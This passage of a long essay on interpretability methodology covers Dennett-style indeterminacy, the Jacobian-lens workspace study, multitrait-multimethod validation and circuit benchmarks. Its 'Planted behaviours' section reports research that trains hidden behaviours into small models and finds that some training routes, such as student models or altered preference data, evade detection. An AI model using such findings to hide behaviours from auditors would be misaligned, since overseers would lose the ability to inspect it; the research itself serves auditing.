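Jonas and Kording conclude that more data alone will not lead neuroscientists to understand the brain, and that they should first test their methods on artificial systems whose workings are known. This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was a hard test of the methods because the simulation only started the games, and starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one operation.

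As with a neural network, researchers can record everything in the chip, repeat a run exactly and change any part. The methods failed even with this full access. There was a fact about how the chip was organised, and the methods did not reveal it, so failing to find one clear answer is weak evidence that there is none. This gives realists only limited support against Dennettians, because engineers designed the chip in separate modules, and a trained network may not have any.

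Interpretability researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists. They can write prompts that isolate one operation and patch in a different value instead of destroying a component. They can also follow the advice to test their methods on known systems, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their small two-rule transformers.

### Levels of explanation and degeneracy

Jonas and Kording judged their results against David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's three levels of explanation: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. In 2024 Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed a framework for interpretability that draws on the same tradition in cognitive neuroscience. They argue that critics of interpretability raise objections that cognitive neuroscientists have already faced, and they recommend explanations that connect the levels, so that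 findings at one level limit what can be true at another.

The framework helps describe some disagreements. Two researchers who find different connections may agree about the algorithm and disagree only about the parts that carry it out. But connecting the levels does not guarantee a single explanation. In the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, more than one algorithm perfectly matched the same network's parts.

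Biologists call it "degeneracy" when different structures perform the same function. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They varied the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. More than 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different settings from one another.

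Degeneracy can make a correct experiment give different results in different animals. Suppose a cell fires if its two currents add up to at least 5. In one animal the currents are 9 and 1, and in another they are 1 and 9. Blocking the first current silences the cell in the first animal but not in the second. The remaining current averages 5, just enough for the cell to fire, but that average describes neither animal. Researchers who study one trained network avoid this problem because every copy is identical, but they face it if they train the network from several random seeds and expect to find the same circuit each time.

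Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) compare their results to biological degeneracy because many different circuits in a language model did the same job. They also compare the extra connections found for one group of words to spandrels, the term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used in 1979 for features of an organism that are by-products rather than adaptations. In this analogy, the extra connections would be by-products of the search.

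The comparison with spandrels seems apt, but the one with degeneracy needs care. Each of the 400,000 lobster circuits is a complete system that produces the rhythm by itself, whereas the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared within a model are different selections from the same fixed set of connections. They may differ because the model has several routes to the same answer, which would be degeneracy, or because the search kept some connections that hardly matter, which would not be.

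The way researchers test circuits also affects how different the circuits seem. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component whose output the circuit uses, including many connections that the search had rejected. In tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. A circuit could therefore appear to work well because of connections outside it.

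## What stays undetermined when every activation can be read

Dennett argued that some questions about a person's experience would have no answer even for scientists who knew when and where every representation arose in the nervous system. Neuroscientists are far from knowing this about a brain, but anyone with a copy of a language model can come close to knowing it about the model. This access does not refute Dennett, because he already accepted that representations occur at definite times and places.

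His view does not imply that activations depend on the method either. A coordinate that is 2.5 in a particular run is 2.5 whether or not anyone prints it. The effect of an exact intervention is equally definite.

Reading every activation may not settle how to describe these facts in terms of beliefs and decisions. Dennett's claim about probes concerned the stream of consciousness, and nobody knows whether a language model has one. But his argument also applies to asking when a model decided on an answer, if the question assumes a single moment of decision and the network contains only a series of gradual changes. His separate claim about belief applies more directly. Two interpretations of a model could predict its behaviour equally well, and the activations might give no reason to prefer either.

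### When a model settles on an answer

Suppose a six-layer model is given "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" and outputs "Paris". At the last token, one coordinate of the activation holds the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". It starts at −3 because the model favours Rome when it has no information about the country. Attention then copies that information from earlier tokens, adding 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4 to the coordinate in layers one to six. On a matching prompt about prosecco, which comes from Italy, attention subtracts the same amounts.

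A researcher can also patch the coordinate after any one layer of the champagne run with its value from the prosecco run. The later layers still add their usual amounts for champagne.

| After layer | Champagne run | Prosecco run | Final output if patched at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | −7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | −11 | −7 |
| 6 | 9 | −15 | −15 |

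Five ways of finding out when "Paris" arrived give five different layers:

- The *tuned lens* passes an activation through a linear map that researchers have trained to match the model's eventual output. Suppose a second coordinate marks both prompts as being about wine, and that in the training text, passages about wine lead to "Paris" more often than to "Rome". The tuned lens then favours "Paris" after layer 1.
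- A probing classifier trained on equal numbers of champagne and prosecco prompts succeeds after layer 2, where the two runs first differ.
- The *logit lens* applies the model's own final step to an earlier activation, as if the remaining layers did not exist. It first favours "Paris" after layer 4.
- Patching first changes the answer to "Rome" after layer 5.
- When someone asks the model, it writes that it settled on Paris at the very last step, which would be layer 6.

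A realist can reject two of these results. The tuned lens also favours "Paris" after layer 1 of the prosecco run, so it is responding to wine. The model's account is poor evidence too, since earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's explanation of how it adds numbers has little to do with how it adds them.

That leaves layers 2, 4 and 5, each of which is the correct answer to a specific question. After layer 2, the activation distinguishes France from Italy. After layer 4, the model would output "Paris" if it stopped there. If someone patches in the prosecco value after layer 5, the remaining layers cannot restore "Paris". It is unclear what further fact would make one of these the moment of decision.

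The layer at which the model becomes committed depends on the replacement, which weakens the argument that the model decides at layer 5 because deciding involves commitment. Suppose the researcher patches from a prompt that names no country, for which the coordinate stays at −3. The final output is then 1 if the patch is made after layer 5 and −3 if it is made after layer 6, so the answer changes only at layer 6. A Dennettian would say that someone who knows all these numbers and still asks when the model *really* decided has nothing left to find out.

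Other networks might have a clear moment of decision. If layer 5 added all 12 units and the other layers added nothing, the classifier, the logit lens and both kinds of patch would all identify layer 5. Whether such a moment exists is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between prompts.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a division inside Claude models that might help answer such questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a small set of representations that a model can report, control and reason with, among a much larger amount of processing that it cannot use in these ways. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to the thoughts that people can describe and deliberately control.

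They started by looking for "verbalizable" representations, which are ready for the model to put into words if the occasion arises. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, which measures how a small change in the activation at token $t$ affects the last layer's activation at $t'$, the same token or a later one. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final step gives a score for every word or piece of a word in the vocabulary. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged.

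The averaging is meant to distinguish a general tendency to produce a word from an effect specific to one prompt. A direction that raises the logit for "spider" by 0.5 per unit in every context has an average effect of 0.5, while one that raises it by 20 in one context out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others averages only 0.02.

Each token in the vocabulary has one J-lens direction per layer. The J-space is the set of activations one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. There are more directions than coordinates, so without this limit one could build the same activation in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

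### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether models use these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of two directions an activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readings of the model's middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 prompts with one unstated step, such swaps made the answer that matched the new word the top prediction 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

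Swapping the unstated animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

The claim that the J-space is a *privileged* format goes further, because it would be false if directions outside the J-space worked just as well. To test this, the researchers constructed another direction for each unstated concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the J-lens. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part on 90 prompts.

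| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the averaged direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part had most of the effect, and the larger part seems to have worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. In another experiment, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a wide enough band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

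Some of this influence is a consequence of how the J-lens selects directions. In the two-coordinate network, the mean difference (2, 2) splits into (2, 0), which lies along the Jacobian (1, 0) and has the whole effect on the output, and (0, 2), which has none. In an outside commentary on the study, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long similarly argue that the J-lens should be expected to find directions with large internal effects, even if those directions have little else in common (in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

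They are right that the result is not trivial. The J-lens selects the "spider" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "spider", which does not guarantee that swapping it will change the model's answer from "8" to "6". The definition also does not guarantee that one swap of "France" for "China" will change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but that swap changed all three. Across 16 types of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength.

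Nanda repeated parts of the study using Qwen 3.6 27B and a J-lens made from only 25 prompts. He reports that the core claims held up, although some effects were weak. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in his experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but sees nothing "canonical" about the J-lens as a way of reading it.

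One result from the original study supports that caution. The models' MLP layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but in some layers they amplified certain sparse autoencoder directions even more. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the J-lens only approximates the representations the models use.

### A canonical draft or fame in the brain

The J-space study was inspired by global workspace theory, in which the brain's many specialised processes share information by broadcasting a small selection of it. If the J-space contained one official series of contents, it would resemble the single stream that Dennett denied. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, instead connect the J-space with Dennett's later comparison of consciousness to fame, because many processes can use what it contains.

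The comparison with fame fits some results better than others. Dennett denied that contents must enter a special medium of representation to become conscious. He thought they stay where they are and gain influence over other processes. A privileged format sounds more like the medium he rejected, although the J-space is spread over many layers and has no separate location.

Dennett also insisted that fame requires actual influence, not just the potential for it. He imagined a first-time novelist who is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show when an earthquake destroys San Francisco. The earthquake takes up all the news coverage, so the novelist does not become famous that week. The J-lens measures something like the potential for influence, since it finds directions that would tend to make the model say a word in an average context.

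In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage without being told the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named when asked, and changed its example of a famous author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the swap. In that task, "Spanish" was in the J-space but lacked the influence that Dennett required for fame. A swap that changes the output is therefore better evidence of fame than a J-lens reading.

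The case for a single official draft is even weaker, because the J-lens gives a separate reading for each token at each layer. Butlin and colleagues distinguish a privileged set of representations from a privileged stream, in which the representations would share mechanisms and influence which ones enter next. They find strong evidence for a set but only suggestive evidence for a stream.

### A sharp change partway through

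Gurnee and colleagues found workspace-like contents from about 38 per cent of the way through the layers to about 92 per cent. They admit that this pattern could be an artefact of the J-lens, which might simply fail to read earlier layers. So they also ran a test that does not use it. They blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured how far the resulting activation lay along the line from one country to the other:

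$$\text{share} = \frac{(h-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two unblended countries at the same layer, so the share is 1 for country A and 0 for country B. In early layers, the share rose smoothly with the proportion of A in the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as the proportion changed.

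This is good evidence for the realist because it shows fairly exactly when the model resolves an ambiguous word to one reading. Dennett conceded to Georges Rey that a certain kind of dividing line would let inspection settle some disputes about timing, and a sharp transition could give a network such a line. It would show when the model resolves the word, but not whether the model experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

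Their arithmetic example shows the order of the steps clearly but is less exact about the layer at which each happens. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to work out 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens ranking, 21 reached first place about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching pointed to the same depths. But all three numbers had been rising in the ranking together in earlier layers, so counting a number as present once it entered the top 100 would put each step earlier than waiting for it to reach first place.

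### How many concepts the J-space holds

To estimate the J-space's capacity, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens directions, adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. They typically needed about 25 in the middle layers, far more than the three or four items people are usually thought to hold in working memory.

Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the technique raises the count, because it lists output tokens and several tokens can describe one object or scene. Later experiments support them. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the J-space at a time across the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. But after the first few words of a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared, including words the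 model had not yet reached. The model seems to have represented the category through many of its members.

The technique could also make the count too low. Butlin and colleagues point out that the J-lens may miss concepts that have no single token in the vocabulary, such as, possibly, "sheepdog". The number of J-lens directions that pass a stated test is a definite fact about the model. The number of *concepts* the model is representing also depends on whether "whale", "shark" and "ocean" count as three concepts or as parts of one. Reading more activations will not answer that, although an experiment could show whether the three always appear and disappear together.

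### Real patterns in grammar

A related debate is about whether language models contain the structures that linguists describe. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to commentaries on an earlier article about what language models can contribute to linguistics. They think linguistic theory has identified many of the most important "Real Patterns" of language, and that these help explain both brains and language models. Millière, one of the commentators, calls their position "a compelling middle path" because they want neither to replace linguistic theory with language models nor to ignore the models.

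A grammar could meet Dennett's standard for a real pattern just by summarising what a model writes, even if nothing inside the model corresponded to a noun phrase. Futrell and Mahowald want to know about the inside too, and they call for mechanistic work to find out which representations are real, citing commentaries by Millière and by Nefdt and Ladyman. They argue that classifiers and interventions already show the *kinds* of structure that linguists posit, although models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and store the structure in an unexpected form, as a geometry of vectors.

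Two rules can fit the same training data. To turn "The bird will fly" into a question, one can move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause, and both rules give "Will the bird fly?" With "The bird that can sing will fly", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Can the bird that sing will fly?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained on such transformations learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a different training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. Each network had therefore learned a particular rule, and testing it on new sentences could show which one.

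The choice between broader theories may be less definite. Futrell and Mahowald consider language models compatible with generative linguistics, which explains language by formal rules for building sentences, and a success for usage-based linguistics, which explains it by patterns that speakers learn from use. If both theories predicted the same behaviour and the same effects of every intervention, a Dennettian would say there is no deeper fact about which is right. But the theories may describe different things, such as the structure a model ends up with and how it learned that structure.

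### Whether causal role settles content

A realist can reply that what a state represents depends on what produces it and what it affects. If a state arises when a prompt implies France, and replacing it with the state for China makes the model answer "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", it is hard to see what the first state could represent other than France.

Causal role can distinguish between two similar contents. Nanda considered whether models might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying the country. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well in the same layers. In Claude, swapping the unstated step, such as the country, worked much better in the middle layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. He thinks the explanation may be correct for some of the easier questions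 he gave Qwen, where swapping the answer worked better. Whether a model represents France or Frenchness therefore seems to have an answer, though it may differ between models or prompts.

Sometimes the parts of a model have clear contents but the model as a whole does not have a clear belief. After the swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model identified the passage's language as French and named a French author. But it continued the passage in Spanish, and when the passage contained a French sentence, it still detected the change of language. It is therefore unclear whether the model believed that the passage was in Spanish.

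A realist can say that one state represented French and controlled the model's reports, while others represented Spanish and controlled its writing. Nothing about these states is hidden. But people normally use "believe" for a state that guides both what someone says and what they do, and after the swap no single state did both. Similarly, we can describe Pierre's state of mind completely without being able to say whether he believes that London is pretty. Without the swap, the model says that the passage is in Spanish and continues it in Spanish, so this difficulty does not arise.

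## Tests that a finding should pass

Some questions about a model's beliefs may have no answer, but researchers still have to decide which findings to trust. Psychologists who measure personality have the same difficulty, and one of the tests they use to check their findings is a good place to start.

### A matrix of properties and methods

A child's score for honesty depends partly on the child and partly on whether the researcher used classmates' ratings or a written test. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. In one study they discuss, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected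 a general impression of each child more than either trait.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a model's 40 layers matter for truth and which for sentiment. For each layer, the researcher records the accuracy of a probing classifier and the effects of patching and steering. The table gives made-up correlations across the layers. The numbers in brackets come from repeating one method with new prompts.

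| | Truth, classifier | Sentiment, classifier | Truth, patching | Sentiment, patching | Truth, steering | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, classifier | (0.92) | | | | | |
| Sentiment, classifier | 0.60 | (0.94) | | | | |
| Truth, patching | 0.15 | 0.20 | (0.85) | | | |
| Sentiment, patching | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.88) | | |
| Truth, steering | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
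| Sentiment, steering | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.86) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Measurements of one property by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measurements that share neither property nor method.
3. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different properties by the same method.
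4. The properties should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods one uses. Checking this takes at least three properties.

Sentiment meets the first two requirements, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 across methods, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 for pairs that share neither a property nor a method. The sentiment classifier fails the third, because it correlates more strongly with the truth classifier (0.60) than with the other measures of sentiment. Truth fails all three. Truth and sentiment correlate at 0.25 or less when measured by different methods, so the classifiers probably improve in the same layers whatever they are trained to predict. A researcher who used only classifiers might have concluded from the 0.60 that the model handles truth and sentiment in the same layers.

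The numbers in brackets measure stability, and the correlations between different methods for one property measure convergence. In this example, the findings about truth are stable but do not converge. Campbell and Fiske treat the difference between stability and convergence as one of degree, since two methods can be more or less alike.

When methods disagree about a trait, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither method measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. In a network, each method may also have correctly measured a different fact, such as where truth can be decoded and where the model uses it. The correlations alone do not show which explanation is right. All three methods can also share a mistake that the correlations do not reveal, such as relying only on statements without the word "not". And methods that distinguish truth from sentiment may still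 confuse truth with something the researcher did not measure, such as confidence.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the matrix to 56 AI benchmarks, using results from 53 models. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes ranked the models more alike than benchmarks of the same concept did. One score meant to measure social bias had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. However, a weak correlation is harder to interpret here than in the example, because two benchmarks may define "bias" differently and both be valid. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a related ambiguity in psychology, over what counts as a trait and what counts as a method, has limited the use of modern statistical versions of the matrix.

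### How much agreement proves

According to the argument from robustness, agreement between methods is strong evidence for a finding if the methods' faults are unrelated. A simple calculation shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the hypotheses a researcher tests are true, and that the method gives a positive result for 80 per cent of the true ones (its power) and 10 per cent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 160 true ones and 80 false ones would test positive, so 67 per cent of the positive results would be correct.

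The researcher then applies a second method with the same power and false-positive rate to those 240 hypotheses. If the two methods' errors are independent, the second confirms 128 of the true hypotheses and 8 of the false ones, so 94 per cent of the confirmed hypotheses are true. If the methods share all their errors, the second confirms all 240, and the share that are true remains 67 per cent.

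Most pairs of methods are probably somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the proportion of hypotheses for which the second method just repeats the first one's result. Then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{both positive}) = \frac{0.2\,[0.8s + 0.64(1-s)]}{0.2\,[0.8s + 0.64(1-s)] + 0.8\,[0.1s + 0.01(1-s)]}$$

| Share of results repeated ($s$) | Probability that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% |
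| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 100% | 67% |

If the second method repeats the first method's result in 10 per cent of cases, the proportion of agreed findings that are wrong rises from 6 to 10 per cent. If two independent methods disagree, the probability that the finding is correct falls to 31 per cent, which is still higher than the original 20.

Interpretability methods can share errors because they use the same prompts, the same layer, or the same assumption that the network stores properties along linear directions.

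| Pair of methods | What they share | Mistake that both could make |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights and mean difference from the same activations | Prompts, labels, layer, linearity | Finding a property that only accompanies the labelled one |
| Classifier, then steering along its weights | The direction, and so everything behind it | Naming the direction after the wrong property |
| Patching, then steering at the layer that patching picked | Layer | Missing a mechanism in another layer |
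| Patching with the same corrupted prompts but two metrics | Replacement values | Missing information that both prompts contain |

The second pair in the table is better evidence than the first, because steering can fail if the network ignores the direction. Researchers could also reduce sharing directly by having a second team write its own prompts, choose layers without seeing the first team's results, and also test for nonlinear representations. The same answer from that team would be much stronger evidence of convergence than the same answer from another classifier trained on the original data.

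### Networks with known answers

The calculation used made-up values for power and false positives. Researchers can measure the real ones only where they already know the right answer.

The simplest way to test a measure is to apply it to artificial data with known values. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, does this for a measure of how much of a representation comes from an interaction between two factors. The study generated representations without a language model, in 252,000 runs. The measure reported an interaction in 5 per cent of the runs that had none, and in every run where an interaction made up 3 per cent of the representation. These results give both a false-positive rate and a power, but only for data that satisfy the assumptions used to generate them.

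Researchers can also construct a whole network. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns human-readable code into a transformer, so researchers know the network's mechanism in advance. But compiled networks may differ from trained ones, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from Tracr models may not carry over to naturally trained transformers.

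*InterpBench* (2024) partly addresses this concern with 86 transformers that researchers trained to implement known circuits. The search that tests connections one at a time was substantially better than subnetwork probing at finding the true circuits in these models, and about as good as a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. *InterpBench* describes this as a worst-case analysis, arguing that methods that fail here will not give faithful results in leading language models. That seems likely, though a method might also fail because of something peculiar to the artificial training. Success on these transformers does not show that a method will work on a model that nobody trained to contain a particular circuit.

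Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combine one network that has a known circuit with four ordinary language models. Because nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, they measure how faithfully a proposed circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full network $N$:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

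Here $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. If $m$ is 4 for the full network, 0 for the ablated one and 5 for the circuit, then $f$ is 1.25. That is a good result if the goal is to find components that help the model, but an error of 0.25 if the goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes.

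*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results on the same benchmark. The table compares some of the standard methods on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The first score, AUROC, is the chance that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. The second is the average error in $f$, so lower is better.

| Method for ranking connections | Finding the known circuit | Error in GPT-2 Small | Error in Qwen-2.5 |
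|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients on the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

All four methods do much better than random ranking, but the two kinds of score order them differently. The method that uses average values is the second best at finding the known circuit but by far the worst of the four in GPT-2 Small. One likely reason is that the shared task tested every circuit by replacing activations with their values from another prompt, which favours methods that ranked the connections using the same kind of replacement. The comparison includes only one known circuit, which is too little evidence to say which score is the better guide. New methods from the participating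 teams reduced the error slightly further, to 0.02 in GPT-2 Small.

The benchmark also covers methods for locating a variable, such as the answer to a question, inside an activation. Mueller and colleagues found that linear maps trained on interventions did best, and that directions from sparse autoencoders were no better than single coordinates. One team in the shared task later raised the scores with nonlinear maps. The higher scores may reflect real progress, but nonlinear maps can score well even on untrained networks. The benchmark's private test questions include names missing from the public data, which would at least expose a map that had memorised names.

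Benchmarks with known answers also have only one correct circuit by design. If a search finds a different circuit that works equally well, it counts as wrong because the designers intended another one. In an ordinary model, no designer intended a particular circuit, so researchers can't choose between equally good circuits this way.

### Planted behaviours

Researchers also train language models to have an unusual behaviour, then check whether interpretability methods can uncover it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the methods' success depends on how the behaviour was trained into the model.

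The researchers planted three harmless behaviours in small models: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They trained each behaviour into OLMo2-1B in seven ways and made further versions from a Gemma model of similar size, for a total of 61 models. Some of the training used example conversations, some used documents that implied the behaviour, and some used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The most realistic method altered part of the preference data in OLMo's original training, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models, which learned a behaviour only from another model's answers.

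A behaviour that appears more often may be easier to detect. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often when the relevant topic came up. With few exceptions, the rates were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the most realistic training method. They then applied four interpretability methods: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

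| Models | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Behaviour trained in directly | 41.1% |
| All students of those models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Altering the original training data also usually made the behaviour hard to find, with an average accuracy of 10.8 per cent. But the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability method. Earlier work had found that mixing in unrelated training data made detection harder. Here it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data had little effect, so chance does not seem to explain the differences, although Szablewski and colleagues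 checked this only for the false facts about cakes.

One proposed explanation is that directly trained models may be easy to interpret partly because their training text is stylistically unnatural. A student model trained on ordinary-looking answers would not pick up that style. If this is right, some earlier successes came more from detecting traces of the training than from finding the behaviour itself.

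This is a serious problem for using planted behaviours to measure a method's power. A success rate of 41 per cent on one set of models is weak evidence of the rate on models that acquired the behaviour differently, and nobody knows which set is most like a model that developed a behaviour naturally. This matters most when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the method produces no false positives. A failed search lowers that chance to 13 per cent if the method's power is 41 per cent, but only to 19 per cent if its power is 5.6 per cent.

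The models had only about a billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger models or for behaviours such as deception. The four methods are also not fully independent, because Szablewski and colleagues applied the two lenses to the same activation differences that they used for steering, and the lenses are identical at the last layer. They recommend testing each method on models made in many ways, matched on how often they show the behaviour. This seems right whatever the exact figures turn out to be. It would test whether a finding is stable across ways of making the network, as well as across settings of the method.

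### Predictions and matched controls

An explanation should help people predict a model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this by showing people the explanation, asking them to predict what the model will do, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. If 80 per cent of predictions are right with the explanation and 76 per cent without it, the explanation improves accuracy by 4 percentage points.

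Testing explanations on new inputs rules out those that only summarise the network's behaviour on the old inputs. It cannot distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for the new inputs, as the three explanations of the two-coordinate network do on every ordinary run. Prediction therefore tests whether an explanation is unique only when a researcher chooses cases for which rival explanations make different predictions.

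Matched controls also eliminate rivals. If ablating a group of components damages a behaviour, the group may carry information specific to that behaviour, or the ablation may just disrupt the model. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random groups of the same size and measuring the effect on other behaviours. They define specificity as

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

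where $s(S,B)$ is the effect of intervening on components $S$ on the target behaviour $B$, and the sum covers the target and all the control behaviours. If the intervention lowers the target score by 3 and each of three control scores by 1, specificity is 50 per cent. It falls to 33 per cent if the researcher adds three more controls with the same effect, although nothing about the network has changed. The list of controls therefore has to accompany the score.

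A random group is often too weak a control, as Yavuz's 12 neurons showed. His values from other questions about capital cities were a better control because they kept what the questions had in common and changed the city. For steering, a comparable control is a vector of the same length from a different task. The best choice depends on which rival explanation the researcher wants to exclude. For probing classifiers, control tasks and untrained networks serve the same purpose.

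### Plans made in advance and analyses across settings

Researchers who try many settings and report only the one that worked can make a weak finding look solid. Preregistration limits this by recording the plan before anyone sees the results. Mahale fixed his analyses and thresholds before his main run on GPT-2 Small, and drafted two abstracts so that he could not present either outcome as a surprise. He also kept a dated record of every departure from the plan.

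Preregistration makes it easy to see which analysis came first, but that analysis can still be a poor one. Mahale planned to test whether his claims about circuits disagreed more often than the circuits' answers did. Overall, the claims disagreed more often by 33 percentage points, well above his threshold of 10. But the gap was below the threshold at six of the ten circuit sizes, so the overall figure was misleading, and he reported both results.

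The most direct test of stability is to run the analysis under many defensible settings. Mahale's rule for when a claim is fit to file with a regulator is one way to summarise the results. It matters which settings are varied. In his study, fixing the random seed, which selected the sample of prompts, lowered the proportion of pairs with different claims by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by about 14 points. A researcher who varied only the seed would therefore have learned little about how much the claim depended on the method.

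The test should also count settings that produce no result. One of the seven published search objectives that Mahale planned to use did not run. Among the rest, the proportion of analyses that yielded no circuit ranged from 0.3 per cent with one metric to 78 per cent with another. Reporting only the successful analyses would give a distorted picture of how often the settings agreed.

### What the tests leave open, and a form for reporting

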